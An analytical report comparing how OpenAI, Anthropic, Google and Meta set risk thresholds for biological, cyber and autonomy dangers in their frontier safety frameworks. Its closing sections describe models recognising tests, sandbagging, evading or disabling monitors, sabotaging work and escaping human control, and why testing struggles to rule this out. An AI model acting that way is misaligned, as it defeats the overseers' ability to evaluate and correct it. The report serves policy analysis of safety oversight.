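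OpenAI and Anthropic also measure the severity of novel weapons differently. OpenAI compares the agent to those in the CDC's top class, whereas Anthropic compares the consequences of an event to those of COVID-19. The CDC's top class includes both smallpox, which spreads from person to person, and anthrax, which generally doesn't. A new agent comparable to anthrax would fit OpenAI's comparison, but it might kill thousands of people in one city without causing anything like COVID-19, and so would not fit Anthropic's. OpenAI's reference to millions of deaths suggests that its staff may have something closer to smallpox in mind.

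Meta's risk levels don't correspond to its three outcomes, which seem to increase in severity from medium-impact weapons to novel ones. A model is High if it would substantially contribute to any scenario under any of the three outcomes. It becomes Critical if it could contribute before full deployment, for instance through theft of the weights or use inside Meta, or if it uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. OpenAI's Critical threshold is therefore better compared with Meta's outcome CB 3 than with Meta's Critical threshold.

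Meta's middle outcome, CB 2, covers a case that falls between OpenAI's two thresholds and between Anthropic's two, in which a skilled, well-funded group wants to produce a known high-impact agent in quantity. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't apply because the group's members aren't novices. The agent isn't novel, so OpenAI's Critical threshold applies only if the model can do all the work alone. A model that could help such a group would probably also help novices, which would trigger the lower thresholds, but a model might be useful only to people who already know how to run a production line.

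Google has no second critical level for these weapons, although the name of the existing one, "uplift level 1", leaves room for another. A model that reaches this level and then becomes far more capable crosses no further threshold. Google would still have to judge the greater residual risk acceptable before releasing the model, but the level of security it recommends would stay the same. Google's wording also leaves out well-resourced groups and doesn't specify whether the team with millions of dollars that Anthropic describes would count as "medium".

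### How the baseline moves the trigger

The baseline is what a person could do without the new model. A weaker baseline makes the same model look more helpful, so the threshold is easier to reach. The following invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose 12 out of 100 novices complete a set of difficult laboratory tasks with the new model.

| What the comparison group can use | Successes per 100 without the new model | Ratio | Gain |
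|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 2 | 6 times | 10 points |
| Tools of 2021 | 2 | 6 times | 10 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 5 | 2.4 times | 7 points |
| Best AI models available today | 10 | 1.2 times | 2 points |

If a developer defines significant help as at least tripling the success rate, the model crosses the threshold when compared with the tools of 2021 but not when compared with the models of 2023, even though the model, novices and tasks are the same. If the developer instead requires a gain of at least five percentage points, the model also crosses the threshold against the 2023 baseline. None of the four frameworks specifies a minimum ratio or percentage-point gain for these thresholds.

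The same caution applies to real results. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found an uplift of 2.53 times. If the comparison group had used an older model that doubled performance, the figure would have been about 1.3.

A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by 30 per cent over the best model before it. By the fifth release, the success rate is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times its starting value. A company that acts when the rate triples would act at the fifth release if it used a fixed baseline, but never if it compared each model only with its predecessor. After that, every equally capable model would also cross the fixed threshold, including models that added nothing to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

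OpenAI's and Google's baselines look almost the same, because few novices could have got much laboratory help from the language models of 2021. But they will diverge as other tools improve. OpenAI's baseline includes only the tools available in 2021, while Google's excludes only generative AI, so it presumably includes today's laboratory equipment and published research. If cheap automated equipment makes novices more successful on their own, Google's baseline will rise but OpenAI's won't. OpenAI might then credit a model with progress that came from the equipment.

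Meta's baseline removes only general-purpose AI, so the comparison group can still use specialised biological design tools. Google's baseline would exclude some of those tools because they are themselves generative. Suppose a skilled group can get halfway to a new agent with a design tool alone, and the rest of the way with a chatbot that operates the tool. Under Meta's baseline, only the second half counts as the chatbot's contribution, whereas under Google's both halves may count.

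Meta uses this baseline to decide which outcomes to cover, whereas its uplift studies let the comparison group use existing AI models. In the invented example, the first approach would give a ratio of 6 and the second a ratio of 1.2. Where possible, Meta compares a model's results with performance it considers sufficient to remove a bottleneck, such as that of domain experts. This avoids the problem because the comparison doesn't depend on what novices could do in 2021.

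Anthropic states no baseline in its threshold for known weapons, so its staff could use any row of the table without contradicting the text. Its threshold for novel weapons gives a 2023 baseline, but only as an example. The choice of year probably matters less for novel weapons, because that threshold depends on whether the team would otherwise have needed a world-leading specialist, and the models of 2023 were nowhere near replacing one.

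OpenAI's tiers use different baselines. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year specified, while Tier 2 uses a 2021 baseline. Because search engines now include AI answers, a model might offer very little beyond today's search results but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021, and so fit both tiers. The stricter reading would place it in Tier 2.

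### Likelihood and severity in Google's trigger

Google's Critical level requires uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. If *p* is the yearly chance of an attack and *h* is the number of deaths it would cause, the additional expected harm is

*p*(with model) × *h*(with model) − *p*(baseline) × *h*(baseline).

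For example, suppose the chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year without generative AI and 3 in 10,000 with the model. Expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, so the model adds one. It would also add one if the chance stayed at 1 in 10,000 but the attack killed 15,000 people. Google's wording can therefore cover both more frequent and worse attacks, and it comes closer than the other companies' wording to the definition of risk tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity.

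The other three developers base their thresholds mainly on something other than likelihood. OpenAI describes a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks as the danger associated with a High model, not as a condition the model must meet. Anthropic's lower threshold refers to the weapon's "serious potential" for catastrophe, which mostly concerns severity. Meta designs its tests to detect a material increase in risk, but its threshold depends on how far the model contributes to a scenario.

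Google's phrase is still ambiguous, because "at severe scale" could describe the attack or the expected harm. If it describes the attack, the one additional expected death counts, since it comes from an event large enough to be severe. If it describes the expected harm, the model would have to add, say, 1,000 expected deaths a year. For an attack that kills 5,000 people, the model would have to raise the yearly probability by 20 percentage points. The first reading fits better with Google's definition of a Critical level as one where a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". But that definition includes no minimum increase in risk, so taken literally, a one-in-a-billion increase would be enough. Google must apply some cut-off in practice, and an outsider who knew it could infer much of the company's risk tolerance.

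The Tracked level expresses likelihood as a "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant harm, and doesn't mention expected harm. So the GovAI critique slightly understates the difference between the two levels, though it is right about the missing definitions.

A trigger that includes likelihood is also harder to test. Researchers can observe whether students complete a laboratory task with a model's help, but they can't observe how many people would attempt an attack. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, an unchanged model would add roughly twice as much expected harm and could cross the threshold. Google probably avoids this by assuming a fixed set of attackers in its reference scenarios, but the framework doesn't describe those scenarios.

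### Which thresholds the text can rank

The ranking is clearest for novel biological weapons: Meta's threshold is the strictest, OpenAI's comes next and Anthropic's is the least strict. Meta's scenario requires a model that can "meaningfully accelerate" a group's work on a novel agent. OpenAI's requires one that enables an expert to develop such an agent, and a model that could do that would almost certainly speed up a well-funded group. Anthropic's requires a model that could take a team of recent graduates all the way from design to deployment, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Such a model could surely help an expert with development alone.

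This ranking depends on reading "expert" as an ordinary specialist, not one of the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind. It also doesn't extend to novel chemical weapons, which Anthropic covers and Meta's CB 3 leaves out. The ranking compares only what triggers a response, not the response itself. OpenAI stops development at Critical, while Meta would normally treat a model that contributes to CB 3 as High and release it with mitigations. Meta therefore responds earlier but less strictly than OpenAI, so the ranking doesn't establish which company tolerates less risk.

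For known weapons, we can conclude much less from the text. Google's Tracked level is stricter than its Critical level because it covers the same people and scenarios but a smaller harm. Meta's threshold is probably stricter than Anthropic's because it covers medium-impact weapons and help that only makes a weak attack worse. However, Meta lists these under catastrophic outcomes, so its "medium" may be larger than the word suggests. Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds can't be ranked because each is stricter in a different way. Meta counts help with planning, and OpenAI sets no minimum impact for a known threat.

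Google's Critical level can't be ranked against any other company's lower threshold. It might be the strictest of the four if "severe" means at least 50 deaths and any measurable increase in expected harm is enough. It could easily be the least strict if "severe" means at least 10,000 deaths and the increase must be large.

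## Comparing the cyber thresholds

Criminals break into companies every day without AI, so a developer has to decide when a model's help goes beyond common crime and could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who would fix them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that most of its members' cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas. One is that the model helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is that it carries out whole attacks with no human involved.

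| Developer and level | What the model must do | Target | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations, or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations; not stated for flaws | No separate test |
| OpenAI, Critical, first test | Find unknown flaws of all severity levels and write working exploits, with no human help | Many hardened critical systems | No separate test |
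| OpenAI, Critical, second test | Plan and carry out a novel attack, given only a broad goal | Hardened targets | No separate test |
| Google, Critical | Give enough help with high-impact attacks | Not stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Contribute substantially to a break-in, at much lower cost or in much less time | Organisations with security typical of their kind | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
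| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find, much more cheaply or quickly | Popular software | Same as Cyber 1 |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Greatly expand fraud, extortion and scams, much more cheaply or quickly | People and organisations | Same as Cyber 1 |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | – | – |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to protect it.

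### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's High level is mainly about the volume of attacks. Suppose a criminal gang can attack only three companies at a time because each attack occupies two people. A model that did their work could let the gang attack 300 companies with the same methods. OpenAI worries that such automation would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, even if nobody invented a new technique.

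A model needs to meet only one of the two tests for Critical. It could meet the first by finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems, even if it couldn't plan an attack. Combining known weaknesses into a strategy that defenders had never seen could meet the second, without the model finding any new flaws. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

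The first test is hard to apply because its terms are imprecise. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and "all severity levels" could mean either that the model must be able to find flaws ranging from minor to the most severe, or that a flaw of any severity counts. The second meaning would make the threshold much easier to reach. "Hardened" is also imprecise, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have reached little agreement on which security practices count as the best.

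Apart from misuse by criminals, OpenAI has reason to worry that a model that can break into protected systems and work for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it. So at High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. Setting the cyber threshold too high would delay both sets of safeguards until after they were needed.

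*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It mainly objects that High requires "automating", whereas a model might enormously boost human attackers long before it could replace them.

Read literally, OpenAI's wording partly weakens this objection. A model reaches High by removing bottlenecks, "including by" automation, so automation is an example and not a requirement. But the company's later governance framework gives the objection some support. It places a model in Tier 1, below High, if the model gives material technical help to active operations that use known methods. Examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that prolongs a campaign. OpenAI therefore seems willing to treat quite substantial help to human attackers as below its main threshold.

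According to the commentary, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that customers access through a developer's servers, because small-scale misuse is likely to come to light first and give the developer time to withdraw the model. This makes a high threshold less worrying, but only if someone notices the early attacks. An intruder who quietly stole secrets for a year might give no such warning. The argument also fails for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

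OpenAI's Astra met the Critical threshold less than 17 months after the company published it, so the threshold was attainable. It may still have been too high, because a less capable model might already have been dangerous enough to need the same response.

### Google's single level

Google's cyber level closely resembles its biological one, but it doesn't specify who receives the help, so it would also cover help to a well-funded intelligence agency. This breadth is unusual, since the Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks mostly concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these may be able to do the most damage.

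"Additional expected harm at severe scale" is even more ambiguous for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because cyber losses often come from many small attacks. If a model led to 20,000 extra ransom attacks a year, each costing $1 million, the total would be $20 billion. That total might count as severe even though no single attack would. The Frontier Model Forum lists a version of this problem as an open question, asking whether to judge a model by the combined effect of many novice attackers or by its help to one attacker with a large target.

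Google has no Tracked level for cyber, so under its rules a model that added significant but less than severe cyber harm would be acceptable without further mitigation. Google says it may add Tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops. The missing cyber level may therefore reflect unfinished work more than a decision to tolerate that harm.

### Meta's three outcomes

Meta has made its first two cyber outcomes easier to reach in at least one respect. In the earlier version that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, Cyber 1 described a company network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login. The new version describes security "typical for that class of environment", which is considerably weaker for many small businesses. Cyber 2 used to require a model to find and exploit flaws before defenders could find and patch them. Meta now compares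 the time the model takes with the time an expert team would need, so a model can reach this outcome even if defenders would have patched the flaw quickly.

The Future of Life Institute complains in its index that the companies' updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Meta is a partial exception for cyber, because it publishes a test with numbers:

1. The model attempts simple hacking puzzles without hints, with ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower".
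2. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it until staff have run harder tests.
3. It then faces realistic tasks. It can earn a High rating by breaking into a simulated company network without setting off standard alarms, or by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software.

A model can pass the first step with a success rate per attempt far below 75 per cent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75 per cent when *p* is about 13 per cent. A model that solves each puzzle on slightly more than one attempt in eight would therefore go on to the harder tests.

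Meta says the final decision depends on "reliable and consistent success", but its example requires only one completed network challenge, again with ten attempts allowed. A model that succeeded once and failed nine times would meet the example without being reliable. Meta's staff could defend rating such a model as either meeting the threshold or not, and their choice would be better evidence of the company's caution than the published percentage is.

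None of the other three developers' thresholds explicitly covers large-scale fraud. Meta's scenario includes scams in which the criminal spends weeks building a relationship with the victim before asking for money. A model could choose the victims, write the messages, run tens of thousands of accounts and help move the proceeds. Google might cover some of this under its separate level for harmful manipulation, but its cyber level concerns attacks.

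Fraud doesn't fit Meta's own criteria well. A million people losing $1,000 each would lose $1 billion in total, but the losses would build up gradually, and Meta's framework is supposed to cover harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta may have included fraud because criminals use Facebook and WhatsApp to find victims. In that case, the extra outcome reflects what the company knows about its own products and isn't good evidence that it tolerates less risk overall.

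### Capability, expected harm and savings

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, Google's on how much harm to expect, and Meta's on whether the model makes a specified outcome much cheaper or quicker to bring about. A change in the outside world can therefore move a model across one company's threshold but not another's.

| What changes | OpenAI, High | Google, Critical | Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 |
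|---|---|---|---|
| Companies improve their defences | No change, unless "reasonably hardened" comes to mean more | Expected harm probably falls | Cyber 1 gets harder to reach, because typical security has improved |
| A competitor releases an equally capable model | OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists | No direct change, because the baseline excludes generative AI | No direct change, because the comparison excludes frontier AI |
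| Human experts get faster without AI | Little change | The model may add less harm | The saving shrinks, and some flaws no longer take a month to find |

OpenAI's biological threshold is protected from the effects of a competitor's release by its fixed 2021 baseline. Surprisingly, its cyber threshold refers only to "existing" bottlenecks, which leaves it vulnerable to such a release. The framework does give 2021 as an example baseline for deciding which kinds of risk to cover, so OpenAI could reasonably apply that year here too, but the cyber threshold doesn't require it.

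OpenAI's approach is the easiest to test in a laboratory, where staff can watch a model attack a copy of a real system. Google needs to know much more, including how many people would use the model and how quickly defenders would respond. Meta needs to estimate what the same work would cost without frontier AI, which gets harder as security experts come to rely on AI.

Meta's one-month test is also inexact, because Meta doesn't give the size of the team. If a flaw takes 60 person-days to find and the work divides neatly, three people need 20 working days, or about a month, while 12 people need only a week, so the flaw would count only with the smaller team. Meta doesn't say how large a saving has to be to count as "significantly less" either, so it's unclear whether cutting the cost of a search from $100,000 to $50,000 would qualify.

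The wording does support a rough ranking for finding software flaws. OpenAI's High level is the lowest because it sets no minimum difficulty. Next is Meta's Cyber 2, which requires finding flaws that would take experts a month, followed by OpenAI's first Critical test, which requires exploits for many hardened critical systems. Google's level has no fixed place because it depends on the resulting harm.

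### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic used to list cyber among the capabilities it was monitoring. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier revision, notes that the policy said "Cyber Operations" capabilities "require significant investigation". This entry covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and the Frontier Model Forum still listed it as Anthropic's cyber threshold on February 13, 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, and the current table of thresholds has no cyber row.

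The current policy doesn't give a reason specific to cyber. Anthropic says it wants the document to focus on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and that its Usage Policy and its societal impacts research address other concerns.

Anthropic covers cyber in a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk of cyber offence, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) therefore reports tests under both this framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy.

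Anthropic also limits who can use its models and for what. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, although the scaling policy didn't require this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that automated classifiers label cyber requests to Fable 5, which Anthropic has released worldwide, as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. The label determines whether the system blocks, monitors or allows the request.

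There are at least three ways to explain the missing row:

- **High tolerance for cyber risk.** The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 count against this, since a company that didn't mind the risk would have little reason to turn away customers.
- **A belief that cyberattacks are rarely catastrophic.** This has some support, since most cyberattacks fall far short of what Anthropic means by "catastrophic". When the company proposed a federal transparency law, its examples of serious risks included weapons and misaligned AI but not cyberattack.
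- **Control through another document.** This has the most direct support, because the compliance framework exists and covers cyber.

The last two explanations are compatible, because Anthropic could believe that a cyberattack is unlikely to threaten civilisation and still think it bad enough to justify strict controls. The lack of a threshold is therefore very weak evidence of how much cyber risk the company accepts.

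Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover the threats listed in its policy. Cyber has no row there, so Anthropic could leave it out of a report without breaking the policy. Its recommendations to the industry also set no cyber standard for other developers. However, Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Moving cyber into the compliance framework may therefore have made Anthropic's duties firmer, but also a poorer guide to its own preferences.

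### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a new model can find a serious, unknown flaw in ordinary company software within a day for $500, a task that would take three specialists two weeks and cost $30,000. The model can also write a working exploit, but it can't carry out the rest of a break-in.

**OpenAI** would probably rate this model High, because it both finds and exploits flaws automatically. It makes no difference that people could find the flaws in two weeks. If the model only found flaws and left the exploits to humans, OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether finding flaws was a bottleneck, which it might not be for criminals who usually get in with stolen passwords.

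The model probably isn't Critical, since ordinary company software is unlikely to count as a hardened critical system. But hospitals and power companies use it too, and a flaw in a file-sharing program could let an attacker into their networks. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the "system" in its first Critical test is the program or the whole organisation that depends on it.

**Google** would need an estimate of the consequences. Suppose 40 high-impact attacks a year would occur without generative AI, each costing $200 million, and the model would raise the number to 46. The model would then add $1.2 billion a year in expected losses, but Google doesn't say whether that is severe. If software makers used the model before attackers did and fixed most of the flaws, the number of attacks might instead fall below 40. Google's threshold includes no rule for counting that benefit.

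**Meta's** answer depends on which part of its framework staff apply. The model doesn't fit the Cyber 2 scenario, because experts could find these flaws in less than a month. But the test for a High rating requires a working demonstration against a critical flaw in popular software and doesn't repeat the one-month condition. The model could therefore be rated High if exploiting the flaw would plausibly cause significant financial loss. It might also reach High under Cyber 1, if cheap exploits contributed substantially to a costly break-in. Until the harder tests were complete, Meta would treat the model as High and not release it. If the rating stood, Meta would study whether attackers or defenders gained more, and consider giving defenders special access.

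**Anthropic's** scaling policy has no threshold that the model would cross just by finding flaws. The policy's threshold for misaligned AI could apply if Anthropic relied heavily on the model and gave it extensive access to sensitive systems, where it might use the same skills for sabotage. Otherwise, the compliance framework would determine the model's cyber tier. If Anthropic used the same classifiers as for Fable 5, the classifiers would judge individual requests, so Anthropic could let customers check their own software and still block attacks on other people's.

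## Comparing the thresholds for autonomy, automated AI research and loss of control

The biological and cyber thresholds mostly concern people who misuse a model. Developers also set thresholds for dangers that could arise without any malicious user, and they often group these under the word "autonomy". The word covers three different abilities:

- **Automating AI research:** AI does the work of AI researchers, so new models may arrive faster than people can test them.
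- **Undermining oversight:** a model can behave well in tests and differently afterwards, get past monitoring, or sabotage the work that people give it.
- **Acting alone for long periods:** a model can pursue a goal for days or weeks without direction, perhaps copying itself to other computers and paying its own way.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that designed much better training methods but stopped for approval after every step would speed up research without acting alone for long.

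| Developer | Automated AI research | Undermining oversight | Acting alone for long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Firm threshold | Firm threshold | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI | Firm High and Critical levels | Exploratory tiers, plus topics for research | Exploratory tiers, plus topics for research |
| Google | Two Critical levels | One Tracked level | No separate threshold |
| Meta | A scenario with published tests | Three scenarios with published tests | Listed as "emerging" |

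An exploratory threshold is weaker evidence of risk tolerance than a firm one, because the company is still working out where to set it. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Google treated misalignment as exploratory until April 2026, when it merged that area with automated research and gave it a Tracked level. Meta includes loss of control in its main thresholds but describes its threat modelling there as nascent, so its threshold falls somewhere between exploratory and firm.

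### Replacing human researchers

Anthropic will conclude that it has crossed its research threshold if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. The threshold also mentions research on energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

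Google's automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement test. A model reaches Google's level when it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Because of the difference in cost, AI could meet Anthropic's test well before Google's. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and AI could do all their work for $3 billion. That would meet Anthropic's test but not Google's. If the cost of the AI fell by two-thirds each year, Anthropic's test would apply about 18 months before Google's, because the cost would take that long to fall from five times the human cost to the same cost.

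Google may be stricter about scope, though, because "any team" could mean every team or at least one. If it means every team, the model must be able to replace all of Google's capability researchers, and Anthropic's looser cost limit probably makes Anthropic's threshold easier to reach. If it means at least one, a model that could replace one group of eight people would be enough. The first meaning fits better with Google's explanation of the level, which is that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful ones.

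OpenAI has a similar test for its Critical level of self-improvement, which a model can reach by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI sets no cost limit. An agent that surpassed every human scientist but cost a hundred times as much to run would qualify under OpenAI's wording and fail both Anthropic's replacement test and Google's.

### Measuring faster progress

All four developers also have a test based on how much AI speeds up research.

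| Developer and level | What must happen | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially | Historical rates |
| Meta, enhanced test | The model does the research tasks of a senior research engineer at Meta, or progress accelerates substantially, or both | Historical rates |
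| Anthropic, doubled progress | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | The faster of two rates: what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the best it has seen without such help over at least three model generations |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time, and keeps this up for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

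In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, companies normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold "effective scale-up". At double the rate, a company makes two years' progress in one, which is a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, scale-up. In general, if the normal yearly scale-up is *g*, progress at *k* times the normal rate gives a yearly scale-up of *g*ᵏ.

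| Rate of progress | Scale-up in one year | Time to achieve a 9-fold scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 12 months |
| Double (Anthropic) | 81-fold | 6 months |
| Five times (OpenAI, Critical) | 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold | 2.4 months |

So if both companies started from the same rate, OpenAI's Critical level would require far more acceleration than Anthropic's threshold. After a year, the effective scale-up would be 729 times larger at OpenAI's threshold rate than at Anthropic's.

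But OpenAI always compares progress with the rate in 2024, whereas Anthropic compares it with the rate without significant help from AI. That rate may have changed since 2024, because companies now have more staff and far larger data centres, which could have sped up progress even without AI. The next table assumes that the two companies were progressing equally fast in 2024.

| Rate of progress without AI's help | Rate that meets Anthropic's test | Rate that meets OpenAI's Critical test |
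|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2024 | 2 times the 2024 rate | 5 times the 2024 rate |
| Twice the 2024 rate | 4 times | 5 times |
| Three times the 2024 rate | 6 times | 5 times |

The order reverses if progress without AI's help exceeds 2.5 times the 2024 rate. Neither framework gives the rates needed to check this. The units differ too, since Anthropic measures "aggregate capabilities" and OpenAI measures the time between generations of models. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a normal interval of 20 weeks. But nobody has shown that this step equals any particular effective scale-up. OpenAI's threshold is probably higher, but the numbers aren't enough to prove it.

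Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These would help outsiders judge whether automation had caused faster progress, but none of them measures the rate of progress itself, so they could not settle the comparison.

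Anthropic's starting point also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026, it made clear that it would not count this, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the gains from AI. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, when each advance helps produce the next one sooner.

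Anthropic can act on a forecast, because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Google's acceleration level applies only after progress has sped up. OpenAI's test for progress in a fifth of the time also requires months of faster progress, though its superhuman-agent test can give an earlier warning.

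Even people with inside information can disagree about whether a company has reached such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low.

### Helping researchers and speeding up progress

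OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps researchers, but that help may speed up progress by a much smaller amount. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for people's work and five for waiting while computers train and test models. If an assistant halves the time people need, the project takes 7.5 weeks, which is a third faster. Even if AI did the human part instantly, the project would take five weeks, which is twice as fast. To reach five times the original speed, the company would have to cut the waiting as well.

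OpenAI's High level is therefore probably easier to reach than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI has said that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That amounts to about three assistants per researcher, but the figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving or how useful the agents' work is.

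OpenAI's response at High is also mild. OpenAI requires its High standard of security, but not the safeguards against misuse that accompany its biological and cyber levels. It treats reaching High as a sign that acceleration may be starting and that it should already have made progress on preparing for Critical. It would halt development only at Critical, so a low threshold for High doesn't by itself show greater caution.

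Meta's research tests start at a much lower level of ability. If a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, Meta runs harder tests to determine whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer, or whether AI progress has substantially accelerated. A model can meet the first criterion without any measured effect on progress, so that criterion may also be easier to meet than Anthropic's doubling threshold.

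Of the four, only Meta defines substantial acceleration through public tests. In each of several areas, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, a model must "saturate" a benchmark (score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes better models) within six months of the benchmark's release, and this must happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks within 18 months.

The definition is easy for outsiders to check, but it depends heavily on how hard the benchmarks are. Saturating a benchmark within six months would be remarkable if models scored 2 per cent when it appeared, but could happen through fairly ordinary progress if they already scored 70 per cent. Outsiders also can't tell from the benchmarks whether automated research caused the improvement or Meta just bought more computers.

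Google gives neither a multiple nor a benchmark for "substantially", so its acceleration level could be below or above Anthropic's doubling. Google says it may use information about its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research. Using that information is sensible, but outsiders can't see most of it.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's research threshold, and several of its commitments to delay work or accept outside review apply only to such models. A mistake in placing the threshold could therefore delay these protections. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Its recommendations to the industry go further and would prevent even a chief executive from using internal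 models to help cause a catastrophe.

### Undermining oversight

The thresholds for undermining oversight differ mainly in how much evidence the developer needs.

| Developer and level | What the model could do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | This is "plausible", given the model's abilities, its access and how much people rely on it |
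| Google, Tracked | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight well enough to significantly undermine human control | Google "cannot rule out" this outcome without further safeguards |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Match experts on long, complex tasks and hide from monitors | The model can reliably evade a variety of evaluation methods |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Outperform the best experts, work alone for long periods and hide its actions | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |
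| Meta, Loss of Control 1 | Recognise tests and change its behaviour to pass them | It does so very consistently, or Meta cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence |
| Meta, Loss of Control 2 | Evade or disable monitors while it works | Same as Loss of Control 1 |

Meta's first outcome is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if models hide their behaviour or research moves too fast for Meta's evaluation staff. Its second outcome is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. An early test for this gives the model a main task and a conflicting side task, and checks whether it can do both without doing worse on the main task. In the harder version, the model must also find the monitoring system and get past it unnoticed.

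The phrase "cannot rule out" makes a threshold much easier to reach than a requirement for reliable evasion does. Suppose a model would evade a monitor in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance that it never does so in 100 independent trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Testers would need about 300 trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The model would fall below a threshold that requires reliable evasion, but a company that must rule out even occasional evasion might place it above the threshold even if its tests had found none.

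More trials don't solve the problem if the model recognises them as tests, because it could behave perfectly in all 300 and then evade monitoring in real use. OpenAI's main policy covers this under "sandbagging", which means deliberately performing worse in a test than in real use. It suggests finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

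Google's Tracked level therefore seems stricter than OpenAI's Tier 2. A model reaches Google's level if there is doubt about whether it can get around basic oversight, while OpenAI describes a model that can also evade monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI's tiers also combine stealth with general competence. A model that hid its actions very well but was only an average engineer would exceed the stealth described in Tier 1 without having the skill described in Tier 2.

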